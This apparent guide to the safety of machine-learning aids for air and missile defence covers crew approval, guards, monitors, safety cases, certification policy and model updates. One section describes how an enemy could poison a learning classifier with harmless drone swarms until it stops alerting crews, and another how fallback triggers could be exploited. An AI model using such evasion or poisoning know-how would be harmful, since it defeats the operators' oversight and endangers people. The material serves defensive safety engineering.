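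Finally, operators may not know what the software will do if they do nothing. This confusion could arise with the settings that Jones and colleagues tried, where some of the 17 decisions waited for a person, others allowed a veto and others went ahead automatically. An operator who wrongly expects the aid to wait could let it fire at a friendly aircraft, while one who wrongly expects it to act could let a missile through. For each track, the display should show what will happen if the operator does nothing, such as "will fire in 8 seconds unless stopped" or "will not fire without approval". Having fewer modes would also help, as would a loud signal whenever the mode changes.

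MASH offers some indirect support for simple, uniform controls. Its organisers gave operators the same interface whichever company's software was running, and the project lead from the Air Force Research Laboratory said that it remained consistent and intuitive, though she gave no error rates. A disadvantage of uniform controls is that an operator who has learned to distrust one tool's advice in bad weather may not realise they are using that tool. Showing the tool's name and version beside its recommendation would easily solve that.

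### Does approval give the crew control?

Critics of human approval can argue that, at this speed, it is mostly a formality. The hypersonic missile in Jones and colleagues' simulation left a little over five seconds for each of 17 decisions. The missile in the coastal radar example is slower, but the crew still has only about 56 seconds to fire. If each check takes an assumed 20 seconds, one operator can check two missiles that appear together, but not three. An aid that is usually right also gives the operator a good reason to approve the third recommendation without checking it, because refusing it would probably be a mistake. The operator is then formally responsible for a decision the software made.

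The opposing view is that approving a recommendation is only the last step in a crew's control of the aid. Before an attack, officers can decide which areas to defend, which kinds of target the aid may engage and when it must wait for a person. Operators may have watched the air picture for hours, and a single fact, such as the expected return of two friendly jets, can be enough to justify a veto in a second or two. Carlos Dye, who led the Air Force's own developers at MASH, said that the operator remained firmly in control of the final tactical decisions. Claude also expects to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future". But both were talking about planning that takes minutes, so their experience is weak evidence about missile defence.

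Limits set in advance give people some control over a fast engagement, because officers can discuss them before a missile is on its way. But officers can only set limits for situations they think of. The criteria that matched a Tornado in 2003 were also written in advance by people who had time to consider them. Somebody also has to watch for changes that make a well-chosen limit wrong, which can happen within hours if a flight plan changes, as it did before the Gettysburg accident.

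The critics are largely right about a large raid of fast missiles in which every screen draws on the same tracks. In such a raid, a developer should count the crew's approval as little or no safeguard, and rely on limits set beforehand and on the aid's own accuracy. Defenders of crew approval have a much better case when there are few tracks, the crew has a minute or more, and someone has a separate source of information. These conditions often hold in peacetime, when most alerts are also false, so a crew that checks carefully can prevent many mistaken shots.

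Developers can measure the crew's contribution in a simulator by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones, without telling the crew which are which, at the speed and workload of a real attack. If a crew caught all of 14 independent planted errors, developers could be 95% confident that it catches more than 80% of such errors. Accepting 299 right recommendations in a row would support a claim that it rejects fewer than 1% of them. This would cost far less than 299 live intercepts, but the results would be biased, because a crew that sees an error in about every 22 recommendations (14 in 313) will be more alert than one that has not seen any for months. Testers could reduce this bias by spreading the planted errors over many ordinary training sessions. If crews still miss several of the 14, the developer should not claim their approval as an independent safeguard in the hazard analysis.

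## Limiting the learned component and deciding whether to field it

Developers can limit the harm done by errors that testing and the crew miss. The five usual safeguards each catch different errors, but any of them will often miss a sensor fault if it uses data from the same sensor as the learned component.

### Confining the component to advice or ranking

Under the mildest limit, the learned component ranks tracks for the crew's attention, and written rules generate any recommendations to fire. A wrong score then can't cause a launch by itself. It can still cause a missed threat, because a crew with time to examine five tracks may never get to a missile ranked thirtieth.

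To prevent this, the developer can let the learned component raise a track's priority but never lower it. As an invented example, suppose the written rules miss 10% of hostile tracks, the learned component misses 5%, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the aid's overall error rates depend on how it combines the rules and the learned component.

| Condition for flagging a track | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks flagged |
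|---|---|---|
| Either one flags it | 0.5% | 1.99% |
| Both flag it | 14.5% | 0.01% |

It makes sense to alert the crew when either one flags a track, since a false alert takes only a few seconds of their time, and to recommend a shot only when both do. But the 0.01% rate of wrong recommendations assumes that the two make errors independently, which is optimistic. When a friendly jet's transponder fails, both may flag the jet for that same reason, so wrong recommendations will be much more common than 0.01%.

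### Checking recommendations against fixed rules

A guard is a small, separate program that blocks any recommendation outside written limits. It might block a shot at an aircraft in a protected air corridor, at a target beyond the interceptor's reach or from an empty launcher. It catches every error that breaks a limit, including errors nobody foresaw. Engineers can read the guard and test each of its conditions, so they can apply the full level of rigour to it, which they can't do with a neural network.

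A guard misses wrong recommendations that stay within the limits, such as a shot at a friendly jet outside any corridor. It also does nothing about a missile that the aid never flags.

A guard can fail if it shares a faulty sensor with the component it checks, as the case of the misaligned Iranian launcher illustrates. With the launcher's picture rotated by 107 degrees, an airliner 20 km away would appear about 32 km from its true position. A guard using that picture would place the airliner outside its corridor and allow the shot. Taking the position from air traffic control or the airliner's broadcasts would avoid this error. However, broadcasts can be false and a missile can fly along a corridor, so the guard should withhold the recommendation and display the reason to the crew, without labelling the track harmless.

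Developers may use AI tools to write the guard. Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon software instruction has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The requirement covers code that AI tools write, not the parameters of a learned component.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

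An aid that measures how far each track lies from its training examples can catch a new missile that flies unusually fast or low. The developer must choose how unusual a track has to be before the aid refers it to the crew. In an invented example, the aid refers 1% of ordinary traffic, and a crew can manage the resulting 100 referrals from 10,000 tracks a day. During a raid in the same example, jamming and damaged aircraft make 30% of tracks unusual, so if 200 tracks appear in ten minutes, the aid refers 60. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take one operator 20 minutes.

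The detector misses dangerous objects that look ordinary, such as a cruise missile on an airliner's path. It can miss sensor faults for the same reason. A friendly jet with a dead transponder resembles the many hostile tracks in the training data that also lack a reply, so the detector may not flag it.

### Monitoring for the component's own errors

Johnson proposes "metacognition", in which an aid monitors itself and its surroundings, predicts its own failures and acts on those predictions. Her list of 14 capabilities includes estimating the uncertainty of an output, keeping a record of past failures and checking whether individual parts have failed. When the aid predicts a failure, it alerts the operator and reverts to manual operation. Johnson presents this as a research direction and gives no test results. Some of the capabilities, such as predicting "undesirable emergent behavior", are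 closer to goals than to methods.

Developers can already build the simpler safeguards. An aid can predict where each track will be in two seconds and then compare the prediction with the track's measured position, a check that might have exposed the Patriot's clock error. It can run several separately trained models and warn the crew when they disagree. It can also count how often later evidence, such as an aircraft landing safely, proves its labels wrong.

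As an invented example, suppose an aid normally mislabels one track in 100, and an alarm sounds if it gets four or more wrong out of 100 confirmed tracks. The alarm would sound needlessly about 2% of the time. If the error rate rose to five in 100, it would sound about 74% of the time. Such an alarm is useful over a day of ordinary traffic, but a raid may end before anyone has confirmed 100 tracks.

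Monitoring works poorly against confident errors that every model shares, and a monitor trained on the same data as the classifier can have the same gaps. The misaligned launcher would also pass the position check, because the predicted and measured positions would be wrong by the same angle.

### Falling back to rules or to people

When a guard or monitor finds a problem, something else has to take over from the learned component. Rule-based software can do so almost immediately if it is already running in parallel, but it has its own errors, including any caused by criteria as broad as those that matched the Tornado.

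Falling back to a person takes longer. ARI cites research, including a study of drivers, suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain a basic grasp of a situation, and that their grasp keeps improving until about seven seconds. Seven seconds is more than half of the 13 the crew had left to approve a shot at the faster missile. Manual operation doesn't fix a sensor fault either, unless the crew has another source of data.

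Changing modes can itself cause an accident. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army put Patriot launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. According to ARI, the tactical director in the F/A-18 accident ordered launchers back to ready status as a preparation, and this triggered an automatic engagement. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure. Before a mode change takes effect, an aid should therefore show which tracks it would engage as a result.

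The advice on when to fall back also conflicts. Johnson wants an uncertain aid to hand over to people, while Johnson and colleagues say that engagements may need more automation when time is very short. A fast, unfamiliar missile creates both uncertainty and time pressure, so officers have to decide beforehand which advice to follow in each situation. A ship under attack might switch to automatic rule-based defence, while a battery beside a civil airport in peacetime might hold fire. An enemy who learns what triggers the fallback could use it to force the crew into the weaker mode, so testers should include this tactic in their attacks.

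### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a list of completed tests, it must explain why the tests support that conclusion. In a hypothetical safety case for a track classifier, the main claim might be that using the classifier aboard one class of ship, in one region in peacetime, to rank tracks makes missed threats rarer without making mistaken shots more common. This claim depends on several others being true.

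| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the region's traffic and likely weapons | Checked labels, and tests that leave out a whole weapon type | A weapon that nobody knew about |
| The classifier seldom ranks a harmless aircraft as urgent | A month of silent running, with no such error in 30,000 tracks | Repeated routes, or different traffic in another season |
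| It seldom gives a missile a low rank | Simulated attacks and recordings of real ones | A simulator that gets the missile's radar echo wrong |
| The guard works even when the radar picture is wrong | Tests with a rotated picture and a dead transponder | False broadcasts or outdated corridors |
| Crews perform better with the aid | Simulator trials with planted errors | Crews who were expecting errors |

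Writing the case this way makes its weakest part, probably the claim about missiles, easier to find. It also shows how doubts add up. If each of the five supporting claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

The drawback of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. A Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that those who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer should therefore try to disprove each claim, with enough time and access to the data to test it properly.

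### Comparing crews with and without the aid

Whether the aid is "safe enough" also has to be judged against a baseline, and the natural one is the same crew without the aid. In an invented example, a crew alone misses 10% of hostile tracks and wrongly engages 1 in 10,000 other tracks. With the aid, it misses 4% and wrongly engages 3 in 10,000. The table gives the expected errors when there are 10,000 other tracks.

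| Setting | Crew | Missed threats | Mistaken shots | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile tracks | Alone | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 hostile tracks | With aid | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 hostile tracks | Alone | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 hostile tracks | With aid | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 |

The aid reduces total errors in the first setting and more than doubles them in the second. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it starts to help at 34 hostile tracks.

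A missed threat and a mistaken shot may not be equally bad. With 100 hostile tracks, the aid prevents six missed threats and adds two mistaken shots, so it does more harm than good if a mistaken shot is more than three times as bad as a missed threat. With five hostile tracks, it helps only if a missed threat is at least 6.7 times as bad as a mistaken shot. Missing a nuclear missile may well be that much worse, but missing a small surveillance drone is unlikely to be.

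Design limits can change whether the aid is worth fielding. Suppose a corridor guard brings mistaken shots back to 1 in 10,000 but also blocks a few correct recommendations, so that the crew misses 4.5% of hostile tracks. The totals fall to 5.5 and about 1.2, lower than for the crew alone in both settings. Most of this benefit disappears if the guard and the classifier rely on the same faulty sensor.

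In practice, nobody will know these rates this precisely. A crew using the aid that averages three mistaken shots per 10,000 tracks would make one or none in about 20% of trials of that size. In those trials, it could look as safe as the crew without the aid.

### Who approves an aid

In the US Navy, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines a programme's hazard analysis and test evidence. It also covers the software that controls weapons, which a specialist panel reviews. The board advises on whether the programme should proceed, and another official formally accepts the remaining risk. The greater the risk, the more senior that official must be, up to the Navy's acquisition chief for a high risk. MIL-STD-882E treats unfinished safety work on software at criticality index 1 as a high risk. If developers can't do that work for a neural network, they need either the acquisition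 chief to accept the risk or a design that gives the network less control.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 adds rules for autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

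Many air defence systems don't need that senior approval. The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons used for local defence of crewed ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks, if they do not target people. Both groups must still meet the directive's testing requirements. An aid that only recommends shots would normally count as semi-autonomous, even if the operator has four seconds to approve them. A national shield that chose its own targets would be harder to fit under the local defence exemption. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need an update because there is little agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

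The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered a new version of the 2023 text within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so a builder should confirm which text applies before relying on the 2023 exemptions.

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for military systems under Defence Standard 00-056, and in 2024 it added a directive on dependable AI. A named senior person is accountable for the risk to life, and the Defence Safety Authority regulates independently of the programmes. NATO publishes guidance, including on software safety for munitions, but generally leaves members to approve their own weapons. British and American batteries defending the same base could therefore have similar aids supported by different safety evidence.

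### Changes in Pentagon policy in 2026

Pentagon policy now gives software a larger role and puts more pressure on officials to approve it quickly. Targeting doctrine approved in April describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current practice, but a developer designing an aid for the 2030s has to plan for both arrangements.

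Analysts disagree about the June memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as speeding up adoption and leaving accountability with the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance. The text supports both readings. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders standard testing methods by early October.

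It defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions. A strict reading of this definition could count against an aid that declines to classify an unfamiliar track, although declining may be safer than guessing. Testers could avoid this by judging the aid together with its fallback.

The most direct change to safety reviews concerns counter-drone systems. In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the armed services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must also use applicable test results from other organisations, and give interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*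 (Vincent, 2026) reports that under a later version, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible for a launcher that works the same way everywhere, but a learned classifier's results from a remote desert base could be badly misleading beside a busy airport. It therefore matters a great deal whether reviewers treat busier airspace as a new use.

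Staffing may limit how well anyone carries out these policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and six had identified risks in operational use. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The survey covered too few of the more than 300 projects to establish how common the problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

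### Should certification come before purchase?

People who want faster fielding can argue that delay is also a hazard. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day after the attack. The delay was in distribution, not certification, but the crew was just as exposed. Crews who wait for a new aid also keep using the old software, which has errors too. In the invented comparison, if 100 hostile tracks appeared every month, a six-month delay would mean 36 more missed threats and 12 fewer mistaken shots. Some evidence about an aid can only come from using it, so demanding complete proof before fielding could keep it out of service permanently.

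This argument is strongest where attacks are frequent. It is weaker for the counter-drone memo, which concerns American airspace, where nearly everything in the sky is harmless. The memo also treats the two kinds of error unequally. The Pentagon's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requires a written reason for a denial but mentions no such requirement for an approval. It states that the memo authorises no compromise of public safety, but officials still have a reason to approve if they must explain only denials.

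ARI argues for certification before a buyer awards a contract. By the time a weapon is in service, its makers have already chosen the training data and units have come to depend on the weapon, so problems are expensive to fix and easy to tolerate. ARI wants developers to supply a standard document, called a model card, that lists gaps in the training data, known failures and uses for which the system is not certified. A buyer could then reject an unsuitable aid before awarding a contract. ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for human decisions before autonomous lethal engagements, but it exempts time-critical defensive systems, so certification would matter much more for missile defence.

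In a June letter to Hegseth about the update to Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that accidents could make the United States lose access to foreign bases and airspace, and that adversaries might deliberately cause such accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. If he is right, a mistaken shot does strategic harm beyond the deaths it causes, and could easily be more than three times as bad as a missed threat. The invented aid would then be worse than no aid even with 100 hostile tracks.

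Developers may not have the evidence needed to certify everything before purchase. A small firm can't easily obtain secret recordings, arrange a live intercept or spend months running its software silently on a warship. Strict certification could therefore favour large contractors that already have this access, without making their models any safer.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter from the officials in charge of the Pentagon's new approach to buying autonomous weapons. They said they would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand, and that none would be "declared ready on paper". Performance in the field is valuable evidence about missed threats, but an aid could win every competition against target drones without ever having to recognise an airliner.

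Buying in stages would be better. A small first contract could give the developer access to government data and pay for silent running. The buyer would require a model card at that point and a full safety case before the aid recommends any shots. The buyer could then grant interim approval for the aid to rank tracks where the evidence is good, with an expiry date so that the approval doesn't become permanent by default. Crews under frequent attack would get help sooner, while a battery beside an airport would wait for better evidence of how the aid handles harmless aircraft.

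## Keeping a fielded model safe as it and the threat change

An approval covers one version of an aid, used against the threats its testers knew about. The aid and the threats can both change before the approval expires. Drift is a change in the world or in the model that makes earlier training or testing unrepresentative. Kroll and Berzins ask how to tell when a data set is out of date, how far performance would fall, and whether an adversary could cause the fall.

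### Frozen, updated or learning in service

A frozen model keeps the same parameters while weapons, tactics and air traffic change. Developers can periodically replace it with a retrained version, which they can test first. A model that learns in service changes its own parameters as it processes live tracks, so a crew may use a version that nobody has tested.

Russia's defence minister said in June that drone threats to Russia and its forces in Ukraine change every two to three months (Teslova, 2026, *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system*). He also said that AI-assisted decision-making should reach Russian air defence by November.

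Most public accounts of military models describe periodic updates. In a 2023 exercise, the US Navy cut the time needed to update target-recognition models on underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. This year the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract for software that would let mine-hunting drones learn about new mines in days, Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports.

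In an example closer to air defence, more than 100 Ukrainian firms train models on a government collection of combat recordings, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The collection includes images of Shahed attack drones, and the ministry planned to expand it gradually, according to its *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Firms can therefore retrain their models as new recordings arrive.

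None of these accounts describes an air defence aid that changes its own parameters during operations. DIU's solicitation comes closest, since it calls for models of weapons' performance that update in real time. The Department of Defense's test manual for AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), allows for the possibility by requiring testers to examine any unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system learns from its inputs.

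### A drone swarm that teaches the aid to ignore it

In one scenario that Cruz and colleagues analysed, an Aegis destroyer patrols contested waters. Its aid has observed swarms of drones before, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. A much smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not classify it as a threat, and the drones attack. An enemy could cause this error deliberately by sending small surveillance swarms until the aid treats them as harmless, then sending an armed swarm that looks the same. The enemy would not have to break into a network, because the ship's own sensors would collect the misleading data.

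A simple estimator shows how few harmless visits by small swarms it might take for an aid to stop alerting its crew. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aid starts with a 10% chance that a small swarm is hostile, gives this estimate the weight of 10 past cases, one of them hostile, and alerts the crew unless the estimate is below 2%. After n harmless visits, the estimate is 1 ÷ (10 + n), so the alerts stop after 41 visits.

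| Harmless visits | Estimated chance that the next swarm is hostile | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Yes |
| 10 | 5% | Yes |
| 40 | 2% | Yes |
| 41 | 1.96% | No |
| 200 | 0.48% | No |

The estimator also recovers slowly. After 200 harmless visits, the aid would have to record four attacks before its estimate rose above 2% again, and the ship might not survive the first. Pooling data across a fleet could speed up the deception. If ten ships shared one estimate and the enemy sent a swarm to each of them in turn, the alerts would stop during the fifth round.

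A frozen model would stay at 10% and alert the crew to every swarm. A model that learns in service would stop alerting them after the 41st visit. A periodically updated model would stop at the first update after that visit, unless developers noticed the change while testing the update.

The estimator is not malfunctioning, since 200 harmless visits are real evidence. A frozen model would have raised 200 false alerts, which could make the crew ignore the next one anyway. The mistake is to treat the enemy's next move as a random draw from its previous moves. Developers could set a minimum estimate for any object able to carry explosives, so that past behaviour alone could never suppress the alert. To limit false alerts, the aid could apply this minimum only to swarms close enough to strike before the crew could respond.

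Cruz and colleagues also consider the opposite mistake, in which the aid labels a harmless swarm hostile and the ship fires. They see little danger in this beyond possible retaliation. That may be true of enemy surveillance drones, but an aid that had come to label too many contacts hostile could also lead the ship to fire at an ally's aircraft.

### Forgotten skills, missing labels and feedback

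Training on new threats can erase what a model had learned about old ones. In an invented example, a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 2)² on cruise missiles and (w − 6)² on drones. Training on cruise missiles sets w to 2. If developers then train the model only on drones, w moves to 6 and the error on cruise missiles rises from 0 to 16. Training on equal numbers of both would have set w to 4, with an error of 4 on each. A real network has many more parameters and may be able to do well on both, but developers still need to keep examples of both in the training data.

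Cruz and colleagues advise keeping backups and overwriting data only when storage runs out, starting with the oldest. Deleting the oldest recordings first could be dangerous, because they may include the only examples of a rare weapon. Deleting repetitive recordings of ordinary traffic and keeping those of every confirmed attack would be better.

Conventional systems can also become too specialised. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Navy Times, 2024) reports that Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose centre develops the Navy's surface warfare tactics, recommended setting up ships in the Red Sea to look for the kinds of missile and drone used there instead of Chinese or Russian ones. This is sensible, and a crew can change the settings when the ship moves to the Pacific. If developers had retrained a model only on Red Sea recordings, they would have to restore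 an earlier version or retrain it again.

Retraining also requires developers to find out what each recorded object was. Flight records can confirm that an object the crew left alone was an airliner, but an object destroyed over the sea may leave nothing to check. Suppose a crew fires at 20 objects in a month and two are harmless (invented figures). If developers label all 20 hostile because the crew fired, they train the next version to repeat both mistakes. If they discard all 20, they lose 18 hostile examples. They could instead mark the recordings "unconfirmed" and use each one only after wreckage, video or another independent source has established what the object was.

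Missing labels can make the aid look more accurate than it is. If nobody ever identifies the two harmless objects, an accuracy figure based on confirmed tracks leaves out both errors.

The aid's own output can also distort the data it learns from. UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks* reports that NATO and Ukraine have handed over for testing a prototype that predicts where and when enemy drones will attack, partly from records of past attacks. Such a model could generate evidence for its own mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 drones attack in each of two sectors, north and south, but the model forecasts 70% of the attacks in the north. Commanders move 70% of their sensors there, and each sector detects a share of its drones equal to its share of the sensors. The records then show 35 attacks in the north and 15 in the south, matching the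 model's 70% forecast.

Developers could correct this by dividing each count by the chance of detection, since 35 ÷ 0.7 and 15 ÷ 0.3 both equal 50, but they would need a record of where the sensors had been. An aid that ranks tracks creates a similar problem, because crews examine the top-ranked tracks most closely and so learn least about the lowest-ranked ones.

### Which evidence survives an update

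After retraining a model, developers can keep some of the evidence for the old version but have to replace the rest.

| Evidence for the old version | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Yes, if the aid does the same job for the same crew in the same setting |
| Tests of a guard | Yes, if the guard and its data sources have not changed |
| Label checks on training data | Yes for the old data, but the new data need their own |
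| Error rates from simulation or silent running | No, but testers can replay the recorded inputs to the new version |
| Live intercepts | Only for unchanged parts, such as the interceptor |
| Formal proof about the network | No, engineers have to repeat it with the new parameters |
| Crew trials with planted errors | Partly, because the new version may make errors that the crew does not expect |

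After an update, testers can replay recordings with little effort, but the count of trials without a failure starts again from zero. Testers also have to compare the versions case by case. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 tracks, a new version corrects 150 of the old version's errors and makes 50 new ones, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. But if one of the new errors is labelling a landing airliner as a cruise missile, the update could cause an accident that the old version would have avoided.

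Engineers call a new error of this sort a regression. A higher average can hide a whole group of regressions as well as a single one. In another invented example, ten types of aircraft appear equally often. An update raises the aid's accuracy by four percentage points on nine of the types and lowers it by 30 points on the tenth, yet average accuracy rises by 0.6 points.

A public statement about an update may mention only the overall gain. According to Navy Times, Marks said that changes to Aegis had brought "a significant increase in capability" but would not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes also caused regressions. For each update, a buyer could ask how many hostile and harmless tracks the new version misclassifies that the old one classified correctly.

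### Releasing an update and undoing it

Good maintenance starts with version control, so that everyone knows what each ship or battery is running. The record for each release should cover the parameters, training data, surrounding software, guard's limits and threshold for recommending a shot. The threshold matters because two ships with the same network but different thresholds would miss different threats.

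Drift alarms can run between releases, and some need no labels. Suppose an aid normally flags 1% of its 1,000 daily tracks as unfamiliar, and an alarm sounds if it flags 20 or more in a day. If the tracks are independent, the alarm would sound needlessly on about one day in 300. If the unfamiliar share rose to 3%, the alarm would have about a 98% chance of sounding each day. However, the alarm would miss the drone-swarm trick, because the armed swarm looks just like the familiar harmless ones.

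Engineers can catch that trick in a model that learns in service by having it score the same reference tracks every day and watching for changes. In the swarm example, the estimate for a small swarm halves after 10 visits. An alarm at that point would sound 31 visits before the aid stopped alerting the crew.

Before each release, testers should run the new version on a fixed set of critical cases, such as a friendly jet landing with a dead transponder, an airliner climbing away from a military airfield and a small armed swarm. One wrong answer should block the release, even if the average score is high. Developers should never train on these cases. Testers should add a case after every serious incident and keep the old ones, which are the most likely to reveal abilities the new version has lost.

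The next step is a staged release. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence, describes a "virtual twin" of the Aegis software that runs on small separate hardware aboard ship. Engineers can send the twin an update over the air and test it in the background while the crew keeps using the existing version. This would let every update run silently before crews use it. A few units could then adopt it before the rest of the fleet.

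The Navy followed a similar sequence during the Red Sea fighting. Navy Times reports that the Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tested small changes to Aegis before ships in the Middle East received them. The Navy then sent fixes to deployed ships before adding them to the standard software for the whole fleet, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024). Those ships had the most to gain from the fixes, though a cautious developer would normally avoid starting with ships under attack. Neither article mentions machine learning, so this is evidence only about the Navy's release process.

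Crews also need a way to return to the previous version, which engineers call rollback. The old version should stay on board, ready to run with the current sensors and data formats. An aid should be able to switch versions without restarting, because restarting a Patriot in 1991 took 60 to 90 seconds, longer than the flight of the faster missile in the coastal radar example. Rollback also brings back any weaknesses that the update fixed. To roll back a model that learns in service, engineers would need regular saved copies and a good idea of when the deception began.

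Incident reports should cover near misses and rejected recommendations as well as accidents. In the Red Sea, ships sent analysts an account of each engagement with radar and combat system data, and the analysts sent back immediate advice on tactics and settings. Such advice can protect a crew while developers work on a fix, provided it is specific. The warning that Patriot users received in 1991 was vague, and the corrected software that followed reached Dhahran too late.

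### How often to update

Cruz and colleagues recommend updating the aid's algorithms and its data on enemy tactics at least monthly, but updating the crew's procedures and holding refresher training only once a year. A crew could therefore use 12 versions of the aid between refresher courses, so each release should come with a short note on what has changed and which errors to watch for.

The case for frequent updates is strong when threats change every two to three months. The Aegis fixes took between two weeks and three months to reach the fleet. If the threat changed every 75 days, a fix that took two weeks would be in use for about 61 days before the next change, while one that took three months would arrive after the threat had changed again. This comparison probably overstates the harm done by delay, because an old fix may still work against a new threat.

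But each update could also introduce an error. If, for illustration, each had a 2% chance of adding a dangerous error that testing missed, 12 updates a year would carry a 21.5% chance of at least one such error, compared with 7.8% for four. If approval took three months, three monthly updates would be under review at any time, and developers would have built each one before the previous one was approved.

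The Department of Defense manual requires operational testing to keep pace with developers' changes to a model and to continue after the model enters service. A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) also calls for ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model. Testers may be unable to do this much. In the slides *Test Design Policies and Practices*, Beyrodt (2023), a military test official, states that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". He planned to include regression tests in the follow-on operational tests instead. One compromise would be to run automated tests on every update and hold full operational tests at longer intervals, or sooner after a large change.

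The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests. It also requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, so even an unchanged model may need retesting. An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those already approved. The directive exempts many air defence systems from this senior review, but not from the testing.

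Pressure for speed has grown since then. A January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, calls for the latest AI models to be available within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to the government's top secret cloud. The memo lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

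The 30-day target concerns commercial models, so it matters more for a language model that drafts courses of action than for a track classifier. It could still affect engagements, because the same memo launches a project on AI agents for battle management that extends to "kill chain execution". Developers who build an aid on a commercial model may not know what data the supplier used to train the new version, so they could carry over even less evidence than after retraining a model in-house. In his June letter, Gallego asked what safeguards would accompany any revision of the autonomy directive that shortened testing.

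Developers can avoid some of this conflict by updating different parts of the aid at different speeds. Engineers could add a new drone's known speed and range to the written rules within days, because they can read and test the change directly. They could retrain the network on a slower schedule, with fuller tests. If a model starts making a dangerous error, adding a temporary limit to the guard may be safer than rushing to retrain the model.

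### Approving changes in advance

US regulators have faced a similar problem with AI in medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some other changes still need a new submission.

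A similar plan for a track classifier might let developers retrain the same type of network on new recordings from the same radar. The new version would have to pass every critical case, stay within agreed error rates and complete a month of silent running. A new sensor, a new region or a change from ranking tracks to recommending shots would need a fresh review. The plan would also help settle what counts as a "material change" under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, before a developer has to argue the point under deadline pressure.

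The medical model only partly fits air defence. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, but crews may never learn what they destroyed. Developers also cannot list in advance the changes a model will need to counter a weapon nobody has seen. They can agree on the tests an urgent update must pass, but a month of silent running might be too long for a fleet under attack. The plan could then allow a shorter trial, with the new version limited to raising alerts until it has completed the full month.

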